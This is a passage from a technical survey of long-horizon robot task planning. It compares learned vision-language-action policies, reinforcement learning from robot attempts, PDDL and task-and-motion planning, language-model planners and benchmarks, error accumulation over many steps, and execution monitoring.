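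The low-level policy has a short visual memory, which lets it handle problems such as an arm blocking the camera's view. A video encoder compresses several past frames into the same amount of data as a single frame. The memory covers about five seconds in the main training and up to 54 seconds after further training on particular tasks. π0.7 uses the same kind of encoder.

Torne and colleagues tested the system on cleaning a kitchen and on fetching the ingredients and pans for a recipe, tasks that need up to fifteen minutes of memory. They ran each version of the policy ten times per task or recipe. The robot needed both kinds of memory. Without the visual memory, it could go on wiping one surface indefinitely. The written memory recorded completed steps and doors that the robot still had to close.

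A complete list of past subtasks did much worse than the summary. Human demonstrators usually succeed the first time, so a list that repeats "pick up bowl" three times is unlike anything in training. The summary avoids this problem by leaving out failed attempts, but once a failure is too old for the visual memory, the robot has no record of it and could try the same approach again. OntoAgent's episodic memory could keep such a failure as a fact, although someone would have to write a procedure to use it.

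### Other ways of dividing the work

Google DeepMind offers the two levels as separate products. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that works out the steps, passes them to a VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) adds that the model can direct any lower-level VLA and call tools such as Google Search. With the July 2026 release, the reasoning model became better at detecting when a step begins and ends, and the VLA can now control a whole humanoid, where its predecessors controlled only the upper body. The reasoning model can also talk to people, and one of Google's new safety tests measures whether it requests human help when uncertain. This brings the reasoning model closer than a VLA alone to what the ship job requires.

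*Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a system with three levels: a slow model that interprets the scene and sets goals, a faster one that turns images and touch into joint targets 200 times a second, and a small network that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The small network was the main addition in Helix 02. The levels pass goals as lists of numbers, so a person cannot read them as they can read π0.7's subtasks. In the company's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order. This shows that the system can do the task, but a single video does not give a success rate.

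NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released in 2025, paired a vision-language model with a separate action generator, much as π0 does. In March 2026, NVIDIA previewed GR00T N2, a "world action model" based on its DreamZero research. Such a model predicts both how the scene will look and the commands that will change it, whereas π0.7 uses a separate image generator to predict the scene.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

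Even a policy that copies demonstrations carefully makes small errors, which take the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. According to Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), it is easy to get a robot to succeed half the time from demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

The company addresses this with Recap, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves from the outcomes of its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives every time step except the last a reward of −1. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and the last step earns 0 if it did and a large penalty if it failed. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total remaining reward, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

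The value function makes it possible to find the action responsible for a failure that shows up only later. If a robot grips an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle, the trouble appears when it tries to insert the holder, but the mistake was in the grip. Recap scores each action by its advantage:

```
advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before
```

Suppose that before the grip, the value function predicts 400 remaining steps. If the grip takes 50 steps and the prediction falls to 330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = +20, because the robot made more progress than expected. If the grip takes 50 steps but is poor, and the prediction rises to 500, the advantage is −150.

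Amin and colleagues then retrain the policy on all the data, good and bad. They add the text "Advantage: positive" to the input for actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest, so the policy learns both kinds of behaviour and how they differ. When the robot is working, its prompt includes "Advantage: positive". An operator can also take over during an attempt to correct a mistake, and Amin and colleagues always label these corrections positive. This assumes the operator is right, although they accept that the quality of corrections varies.

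On the harder laundry task and on making espresso, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry. In a narrower test, the policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. The company ran these tests itself, but they compare versions of the same system on the same tasks, so the improvement is fairly convincing.

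With Recap, engineers collect a batch of attempts, retrain the policy and install the new version, so the robot does not learn while it works. People also have to label outcomes and reset the scene, and the robot explores little beyond what it already does. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster method for precise tasks, which extracts a compact signal from the VLA and learns from it with a few hours of data. π0.7 instead learned from the recorded attempts of the Recap-trained policies, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, and matched those policies' success rates with a single model.

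### The case for learning

The main advantage of a learned policy is that nobody has to write a model of the world by hand, as OntoAgent's developers did. Nobody defined an air fryer for π0.7 or listed the ways a shirt can crumple, which are too numerous for any practical set of operators to cover. Learning also reduces the need for hand-written motor control code. Figure says that its balance network, trained on over 1,000 hours of human movement and in simulation, replaced 109,504 lines of such code.

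Learned policies can also recover from failures without a separate rule for each one. If a grasp misses, the next images show the object still on the table, and the policy tries again. Black and colleagues include imperfect data because polished demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. Visual memory makes recovery more flexible. With further training on human corrections, a policy with memory learned to change its grip height after failing to pick up a chopstick, while the version without memory tended to repeat the error.

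Learned policies can transfer skills between robots, which is harder to match by hand-programming. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time. The policy gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the original robot often tilted the gripper. A symbolic plan would also transfer easily, since a step such as "fold the shirt" doesn't depend on the robot's joints, but someone would still have to program the folding for the new arms.

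Learned policies improve with data. In September 2026, Figure took its Helix 2.5 model into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy rooms, make beds and fold towels. *Figure新模型来了*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports the company's claim that pre-training on its large new dataset raised success from 9% to 56%, with the architecture, training method and task-specific data unchanged. At 56%, the robot still fails almost half the time. Ai and colleagues likewise put π0.7's success at 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, compared with often more than 90% on familiar ones.

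Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers repeatedly gain an early advantage by building their own knowledge into AI systems, then lose it to general methods that use more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If robotics follows the same course, larger networks will eventually overtake hand-built ontologies. Sutton named learning and search as the two methods that scale with computation, so his objection applies to the hand-written knowledge a symbolic planner uses, not to its search.

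The usual reply is that robots lack the data that made the lesson true elsewhere. Go programs could play themselves millions of times, and language models could train on text from the web. Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which they believed was by far the largest amount used in any robot-learning experiment at the time. One robot running day and night would produce that much in less than fourteen months. Simulation helps with balance but is less dependable for cloth, liquids and sticky cardboard.

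The shortage may ease as companies use video of people, data from other robots and the robots' own attempts. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would generate 10,000 hours of data daily. But more hours do not necessarily produce a better policy. When Ai and colleagues added progressively worse laundry demonstrations, the policy improved only if the data were labeled for speed and quality, and it could get worse without the labels. Removing the most diverse fifth of the robot data also did far more harm than removing a random fifth. People therefore still supply knowledge to these systems by marking subtasks, grading attempts and flagging mistakes, and they will have to keep doing so as the data grow.

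## Producing a long plan by search or by language model

A symbolic planner finds its steps by search, which Sutton favoured alongside learning. People write the operators once, and the planner works out a sequence of steps for each new job. Search is most useful when the robot has neither a stored plan like OntoAgent's nor demonstrations like π0.7's. Large language models can now produce these sequences too, so designers have to decide how far to trust each method.

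### The cube and the drawer

PDDL divides a planning task into a domain, which describes how a kind of place works, and a problem, which describes one job there. The domain contains the operators and the predicates (properties or relations such as "open" and "in"). The problem lists the objects, the initial facts, and the goal.

Suppose a robot with one gripper has to put a cube from the table into a closed drawer and leave the drawer closed, as in *Atomic Policy*. Five operators are enough:

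| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp handle | hand empty | holding handle | hand empty |
| Open drawer | holding handle, drawer closed | drawer open, hand empty | drawer closed, holding handle |
| Pick up cube | hand empty, cube on table | holding cube | hand empty, cube on table |
| Place in drawer | holding cube, drawer open | cube in drawer, hand empty | holding cube |
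| Close drawer | holding handle, drawer open | drawer closed, hand empty | drawer open, holding handle |

In PDDL itself, the fourth operator looks like this:

```
(:action place-in
  :parameters   (?o - item ?d - drawer)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (open ?d))
  :effect       (and (in ?o ?d) (hand-empty)
                     (not (holding ?o))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, so one operator covers every item and every drawer. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, give the standard rules for applying an action a in a state s:

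```
a is applicable in s if   Pre⁺(a) ⊆ s   and   Pre⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅
the next state is         s' = (s \ Eff⁻(a)) ∪ Eff⁺(a)
```

Pre⁺ and Pre⁻ are the facts that must be true and false, respectively, before the action, and Eff⁺ and Eff⁻ are the facts that the action makes true and false. As in STRIPS, all other facts stay the same. PDDL also treats any fact missing from the starting state as false. This is harmless in a puzzle, but a robot's camera may have missed a mug that is already in the drawer, and the planner would then treat the mug as not being there.

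At the start, the hand is empty, the cube is on the table and the drawer is closed. Two operators apply, grasping the handle and picking up the cube. Picking up the cube leads to a dead end, where no operator applies, even though it looks like progress. The robot cannot grasp the handle with its hand full, and the only operator that would empty its hand requires an open drawer.

The robot therefore has to grasp the handle and open the drawer first. It can then pick up the cube, place it in the drawer, grasp the handle again and close the drawer. This is the six-step plan the solver found in *Atomic Policy*. The order follows from the preconditions and effects, so nobody had to write it down. The drawer starts closed and must end closed, but the plan has to open it in between.

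### What a planner guarantees, and at what cost

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, meaning that each step is applicable in the state where it occurs and the final state satisfies the goal. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A program that searches every reachable state of the drawer problem is both sound and complete.

Both guarantees hold only relative to the model. If the real drawer is locked, the planner still returns the six steps, because no predicate represents a lock. The model can also rule out plans that would work. Suppose the robot starts with the cube in its hand and the drawer closed. A person would put the cube back on the table first, but the model has no operator for that, so a complete planner will correctly report that no plan exists.

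The drawer problem has seven possible facts, which allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the robot can reach only ten of them. Each additional fact can double the number of combinations, so 100 facts allow about 10³⁰. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for operators of this general kind. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. Planning is among the hardest problems in that class, so almost certainly no method is fast on every planning task. The shortest plan can also be exponentially long.

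This result describes the worst case, and many useful domains are much easier. In Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges stacks of blocks, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks always works. The worst case is a property of the problem, so it applies to language models as well as symbolic planners.

### How LAMA searches

LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal described in 2010, is still a common baseline. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and repeatedly explores from one that seems close to the goal. It picks that state using two heuristics, which are quick estimates of the remaining distance.

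One heuristic solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false. The drawer still counts as closed there after the robot opens it, so the last two steps are unnecessary and the estimate is four steps instead of the true six. The heuristic is still useful, because if the robot has picked up the cube first, even the relaxed problem has no solution, and LAMA can discard that state immediately.

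The other heuristic counts landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. Here they include holding the handle, having the drawer open and holding the cube. Landmarks help where counting achieved goals alone would mislead. For example, opening the drawer undoes one of the two goals but reaches a landmark. Once LAMA has found a plan, it keeps searching for a shorter one or one with a lower total action cost until time runs out.

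*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tests how well a related estimate ranks problems by difficulty. This estimate also ignores that actions can make facts false, and it adds up separate estimates of the distance to each goal. Its rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan averaged 0.931 across three domains, compared with 0.400 for a neural network the researchers built for the purpose. The test included only problems that a small exhaustive search could solve, so the estimate may do worse on long plans.

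### When a valid plan has no motion

The operator for placing the cube requires a held cube and an open drawer. It omits how far the drawer is open, where the gripper holds the cube, and whether the arm fits under the worktop, so the six-step plan can be valid but impossible to carry out. For example, if the robot reaches in horizontally and grips the cube by its sides, its wrist will hit the drawer's front panel when it lowers the cube into the drawer. To avoid this failure at the fourth step, the robot must choose a different grasp at the third. The open drawer could also block the arm's path to the cube. The robot would then have to move the cube before opening the drawer, and the model has no operator for that.

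Task and motion planning (TAMP) handles the steps and the geometry together. Its operators carry extra values for the grasp, the placement and the path of the arm:

```
pick-up  (cube, grasp g, path p₁)
place-in (cube, drawer, grasp g, position x, path p₂)
```

The same grasp g appears in both lines, so a choice that suits the first action can rule out the second.

The simplest TAMP systems find a symbolic plan and pass it to a motion planner. If the motion planner fails, they add the reason as a new fact, such as "the mug blocks the cube", and plan again. PDDLStream (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2020) combines symbolic and motion planning more closely. Separate programs propose grasps, positions and collision-free paths, and the symbolic planner treats these as further objects to choose from. Other systems fix a sequence of steps and optimise the whole motion at once. TiPToP, a recent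 manipulation system, also uses a TAMP planner.

The geometry weakens the guarantees because grasps and paths vary continuously, so a program cannot try them all. A planner that samples them can at best be probabilistically complete, meaning that its chance of finding a solution, if one exists, approaches 1 as it runs longer. If it has found nothing after a minute, there may be no solution, or it may not have sampled the right grasp yet.

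### How a language model writes a plan

A language model receives the PDDL files, or a description in plain English, and writes the plan one token at a time. Recent models first write out long reasoning, where they can try a sequence, find an unmet precondition and start again. This is a kind of search, but nothing enforces the preconditions. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), on service robots, lists three recurring failures when a model wrote the plan from a single prompt. The model left out required arguments, put steps in an order the rules forbade, or switched to ordinary prose before finishing the plan.

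A separate program therefore has to check the plan. The standard one for PDDL is VAL, which replays the plan from the starting state, tests each step's preconditions, applies its effects and compares the final state with the goal. Checking is fast even when finding the plan was hard. If a model proposed picking up the cube and then grasping the handle, VAL would reject the plan at the second step.

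A language model combined with VAL is sound relative to the PDDL model, because VAL rejects every invalid plan. It is not complete, because the language model can fail on a task that has a solution, so its failure does not prove that the task is unsolvable.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2024, many planning researchers thought that the checker was the essential component. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) described language models as "giant external non-veridical memories", useful for proposing ideas that other programs would verify. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) likewise argues that the models perform approximate retrieval and that there is no need to ascribe planning to them.

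This described the models of the time reasonably well, but it is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared several generations of language models with LAMA and two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains. These were much harder than the usual tests for language models, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, where an earlier benchmark had at most five. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

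The researchers also ran every task with random strings in place of the names of objects, predicates and actions. This makes no difference to a symbolic planner, but it removes any help that a language model gets from familiar words such as "truck" or "spanner".

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
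| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every individual planner on the ordinary tasks. The language models also wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. Memorised examples are unlikely to explain these results. When the names were replaced with random ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their structure in its written reasoning. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them. Names still matter, particularly for weaker models. When Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the predicates in Blocksworld, the share of valid plans from their language model fell from 67.5% to 40%.

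Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Of the eight domains, the rover domain is arguably the closest to a robot's work. The planners also have different strengths, and adding up the best planner's score in each domain gives 253 solved tasks. Running all three planners on every task would therefore have beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro and still needed very little hardware.

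The clearest advantage of the classical planners is still that they need fewer computing resources. They run on one processor core and typically solve a task in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

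### Results from later models

Newer models are very reliable on some long puzzles. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models for complete solutions to four-by-four sliding puzzles whose shortest solutions had 10 to 60 moves. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each wrote 1,200 solutions without tools or feedback, and all of these solutions were legal and reached the goal.

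Few of the solutions were as short as possible, although the models were told to find the shortest. In the main set of puzzles, which needed up to 40 moves, 26.7% of Astra's solutions were optimal. In the harder set, which needed 50 or 60, it used 71 extra moves on average. Each extra step takes a robot more time, and it may drop something during any of them. Cheng and Ling also chose only puzzles that can be solved without moving any tile away from its target, so perfect completion here does not mean that the models can solve every sliding puzzle.

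Tasks that involve space are harder. *MindTopo* (2026) tests planning with knots, enclosures and similar relations, and GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy episodes but only 18% of the hard ones. *Plan-Bench* (2026) tested 28 vision-language models on reasoning and planning in physical scenes, and the best reached 75% accuracy. *VRBench* (2026) has 50 robot manipulation tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 86 for the task itself but lower on the two measures of action quality, with 65 for tracking and 74 for collisions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best combined score, 54.7. The strongest models usually select the right interactions and lose more points on the geometry, which is roughly what one would expect, since a valid plan does not guarantee a feasible motion.

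### Where language models still fail

Competition tasks state all their rules formally, whereas people tend to add rules in passing. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) added one-sentence constraints to Blocksworld and to a game about finding a coin in a house, such as a requirement that the robot move the yellow block immediately after the red one. A single added sentence often halved the success rate, both when the model wrote the plan itself and when it translated the task into a formal language for a solver. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, lost around 30%.

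This is a serious problem for household robots, whose users will say things like "nothing wet goes in that drawer". But the other models were versions of DeepSeek and Qwen from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not test the larger models that did best against the classical planners. The size of the effect on today's best models is therefore uncertain.

Language models have similar trouble with timing. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested small, fast models on jobs whose actions take different lengths of time and can overlap, as in cooking a meal. A schedule counted as correct only if it was also the fastest possible. When the models wrote the schedule directly, accuracy fell from 96% with five actions to 5% with 100. When they translated the job for CP-SAT, a scheduling solver, accuracy at 100 actions was 83%. Translation into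 a temporal version of PDDL did far worse than either method, so the choice of formal language matters a great deal.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these failures. They gave open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning problems and analysed which questions the models tended to get right together. Two separate abilities best explained the pattern. The first is working out whether an action is applicable and what it changes. The second is working out which facts are reachable and which ones every plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

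The second ability is close to what LAMA's heuristics compute. When the researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the complete set of reachable states, its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to list the states itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it encoded the problem incorrectly.

The study included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini series, and it acknowledges that larger models may differ. They probably do, at least in part, since a model that was bad at judging what is reachable would struggle to write valid plans hundreds of steps long. The finding still matters for robots, because a model that must run on the robot's own computer is likely to be closer in size to those studied.

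### Having the language model write the planner

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, a position paper at the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue that asking a language model for each plan is wasteful because none of its work carries over to the next problem. They propose using the model once, to build a planner that people can test, correct and then run without the model, using little compute.

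They describe three ways of doing this. The model can write code for parts of a search program, such as the function that lists the possible next states or a heuristic for the domain. It can write the PDDL and leave the search to an existing planner. Or it can write a policy in ordinary code that solves every problem of a certain kind. Such a policy might open the drawer if it is closed, put each item in, and close it again, however many items there are.

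Testing such a program on examples cannot show that it always works, but a proof can. Stein and colleagues convert a PDDL domain into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a program called solve, along with a proof of this statement:

```
for every starting state s and goal g that meet the stated constraints,
solve(s, g) is applicable from s and reaches a state that satisfies g
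```

In one test domain, a man walks along a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts there. Each spanner works only once. The program picks up every spanner on the way, which always succeeds because the stated constraints guarantee at least as many spanners as nuts. The method produced a program and a valid proof in 12 of 13 domains. The researchers also reject any proof that alters the statement or adds its own axioms, since language models sometimes produce such proofs.

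This is the strongest support so far for the ICAPS argument, because one proof covers infinitely many problems. People must still supply the PDDL, the constraints and some facts that hold in every state, and Stein and colleagues started from strategies that earlier work had produced.

Language models can also write PDDL, but a proof based on an incorrect PDDL model is of little use. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues had nine language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, write the operators for 24 new domains. The results usually ran and produced plans, but those plans were rarely valid in the correct version of the domain. Newer language models do better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 almost always produced usable problem files in most classical settings, although how faithfully the files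 matched the reference versions varied more.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that all three approaches have trouble when the robot cannot see everything it needs to. They think policy code copes best because it can make the robot look before acting. For example, a policy can include an instruction to check whether the drawer is open, while a PDDL planner needs that information at the start.

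## How errors accumulate while a long plan is carried out

A valid plan guarantees only that its steps fit together. The robot still has to carry out each step, and a small chance of failure at each one becomes a large chance of failure over a long task. How quickly that chance grows depends on whether the robot detects failures and can recover from them.

### The arithmetic of many steps

The simplest model treats the steps as independent. If a task needs all of its n steps and each succeeds with probability p, then:

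```
P(task succeeds) = pⁿ
```

If each step of a 50-step task has an independent 99% chance of success, and every step must succeed, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, the rate falls to about 8%.

Now suppose that the robot detects a share d of its failures and retries each of those steps once, with the same chance of success as before. A step then succeeds either on the first attempt, or after a failure that the robot detects and a successful retry:

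```
p′   = p + (1 − p)·d·p
     = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9979
p′⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90
```

Detecting 80% of failures therefore raises success on the whole task from 61% to about 90%. To get the same result from better skills alone, engineers would have to cut the failure rate per step from 1% to about 0.2%. Halving it to 0.5% would raise success only to 78%. This is a strong argument for checking each step, whether the robot uses a planner or a learned policy.

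The gain depends on how often the retry works. If it works only half the time, perhaps because the cup has rolled somewhere hard to reach, the 90% falls to 74%. If the first attempt broke the cup, retrying achieves nothing. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which waste time and can make a robot undo a step it had finished.

### When the steps are not independent

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, measured how far sequences depart from the model in which each step succeeds or fails independently. They built RMBench-Compose, a simulated benchmark in which a robot presses buttons or moves, covers and swaps objects in sequences of 6 to 18 steps, after training only on single steps and short demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, fine-tuned on that data, succeeded in 85% of single steps. If the steps were independent, a robot with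 that success rate would complete an average of about 4.7 steps before failing in sequences of these lengths. π0.5 completed an average of 0.93 steps when it received the whole instruction at once.

Much of the shortfall came from failing to identify which step to do. The average rose to 3.60 when the researchers' system, Orchestra, gave the same policy one step at a time, and to 7.35 when the policy also received recent images and the locations of the relevant objects. With these additions, the policy still succeeded in only 86.7% of the steps it attempted within a sequence, compared with 95.2% of steps attempted on their own. A likely reason is that each step starts from whatever arrangement the previous one left, such as a cover lying at an odd angle. A success rate measured from tidy starting positions is therefore optimistic when used in the formula.

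The formula can also underestimate the success rate when failures are correlated. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all kitchens and fails 2% of its steps in the other half. Its average success rate is still 99% per step, but it completes 68% of 50-step tasks instead of 61%, because the failures are concentrated in the difficult kitchens. Retries are also less useful there, since whatever caused the first failure is probably still present.

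### Why copied behaviour drifts

When a policy copies demonstrations, small errors also lead to unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger errors. A gripper two centimetres to the left of where any demonstrator would have put it can be enough to start this.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert visits. Then:

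```
cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + T²ε
```

Over T decisions, the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may face unfamiliar states for up to T more decisions, incurring the maximum loss each time. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra loss could reach 10 out of a possible 100. If the policy recovered immediately after every mistake, the extra loss would be only about 0.1. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T, so nobody can improve the general bound without further assumptions.

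Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot acts with its own policy, and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. Apart from a small extra term, the bound becomes:

```
cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + u·T·ε
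```

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost grows only in proportion to T as long as u stays small, meaning that an expert could correct any mistake at little extra cost. Dropping a glass makes u large, and relabelling cannot reduce it.

DAgger takes a lot of human time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* tested a version of it on a simulated task, setting up a coffee station. The researchers restored failed attempts, steered the robot out of trouble by hand, and added 70 of these corrections to the training data. The average score rose from 0.267 to 0.367, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.131), and the researchers could not collect corrections for all 100 tasks. Their final policy often recovered without any such examples.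 After dropping a beetroot, for instance, the robot picked it up and carried on. The paper credits the variety of the training tasks. Whatever the cause, a policy trained on enough different situations can do much better than the worst case.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra softened the theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They analysed policies trained to make the expert's actions as probable as possible, the objective that π0.7's designers start from. For a deterministic expert and n demonstrations, the shortfall in reward is at most roughly:

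```
R · log|Π| / n
```

R is the largest total reward available in one episode, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. T does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, R is 1, and a longer task does not in itself require more demonstrations. The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert and that |Π| does not grow with the length of the task. The second assumption is plausible when a single network makes every decision, although a longer task may well need a more complicated network.

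The result suits discrete choices, where a policy can copy the expert exactly most of the time. Motor commands are continuous, so the copy is almost always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie constructed control problems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert moves smoothly. They proved that any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's data can still make errors in use that are exponentially larger than its errors on that data. If an error of one millimetre grew by 5% with each decision, it would reach 11 millimetres after 50 decisions and 13 centimetres after 100.

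Their proof does not cover policies that use history, change abruptly or add randomness that depends on the situation, nor does it apply if the demonstrations are varied enough. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why action chunks and diffusion-style generation succeed, and π0.7 uses close relatives of both. Task length is therefore a poor guide to how badly imitation will go. It matters more whether mistakes are reversible and whether the demonstrations include situations slightly off the ideal path.

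### False facts in a symbolic plan

A symbolic planner can work in scenes that don't resemble a demonstration, but it can also record false facts, which do no harm until a step relies on them. In the six-step plan for putting a cube in a drawer, this can happen in several ways. The program may record the drawer as closed, based on the camera image, when it is slightly open. The gripper may slip off the handle and leave the drawer shut, while the program applies the operator's effects and records it as open. The arm may knock over a mug that no operator mentions. Someone may also close the drawer after the robot has opened it, leaving the robot with a stale plan, which is one based on facts that are no longer true.

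One false fact can produce others. If the program wrongly records the drawer as open, the precondition for placing the cube appears to hold. The robot then releases the cube above a closed drawer, and the program records the cube as inside. The recorded final state satisfies the goal, so the robot could report success with the cube on the floor. But because the false fact is explicit, one accurate observation of the drawer is enough to correct it, whereas engineers cannot correct a drifting policy by changing one entry.

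Learned policies, like symbolic systems, can follow stale plans. *Thinking in Text and Images* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that first spends about ten seconds generating a storyboard of the whole task, with a caption and a picture for each stage. The policy then uses new camera images to choose its movements but never rewrites the storyboard. Its success fell only moderately when the researchers disturbed its movements by two centimetres or hid 30% of the storyboard. They acknowledge that it remains limited when the storyboard is wrong or out of date.

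### Checking the plan during execution

Execution monitoring means comparing what the plan requires with what the sensors register. The obvious method, checking each step's preconditions just before it and its effects just after, can reveal a problem too late. Suppose the robot has opened the drawer, and someone closes it before the robot picks up the cube. Picking up the cube requires only an empty hand and a cube on the table, so the check passes, and the robot ends up stuck in front of a closed drawer with the cube in its hand.

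A better monitor checks everything the rest of the plan needs from the current state. It can work this out backwards, by collecting the preconditions of the remaining steps and removing those that an earlier remaining step will make true. Just before the robot picks up the cube, the result is:

```
remaining steps:  pick up cube → place in drawer → grasp handle → close drawer
needed now:       hand empty, cube on table, drawer open
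```

The robot now detects the closed drawer while its hand is still free. The planner can start again from the current state and add steps to reopen the drawer. Shakey's PLANEX program used this method to decide when to repeat or skip steps.

With learned skills, somebody has to connect these conditions to camera images. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph in which each step has its own preconditions, signs of success and signs of failure, all checkable from camera images. A log records each decision and each change the cameras detect, including changes made by people. In the paper's example, the robot uncovers a board, a person sprays it, and the robot can start wiping only once the cameras detect the spraying. The design addresses most of the problems above, but the researchers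 have tested only a visual cue that helps the policy find the right place, not the monitoring itself.

Wen and colleagues did test a monitor. While Orchestra's action policy proposes the next movement, a separate network sorts progress on the current step into 11 levels. At the top level, Orchestra discards the proposed movement, marks the step as complete and locates the objects for the next one. The researchers compared the timing of these switches with the simulator's record of when each step was really finished, using 500 cases for each method:

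| Monitor | On time | Too early | False switch at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained only to recognise "done" | 55.4% | 1.2% | 43.4% |
| Progress network, current image only | 77.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Progress network, six recent images | 96.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

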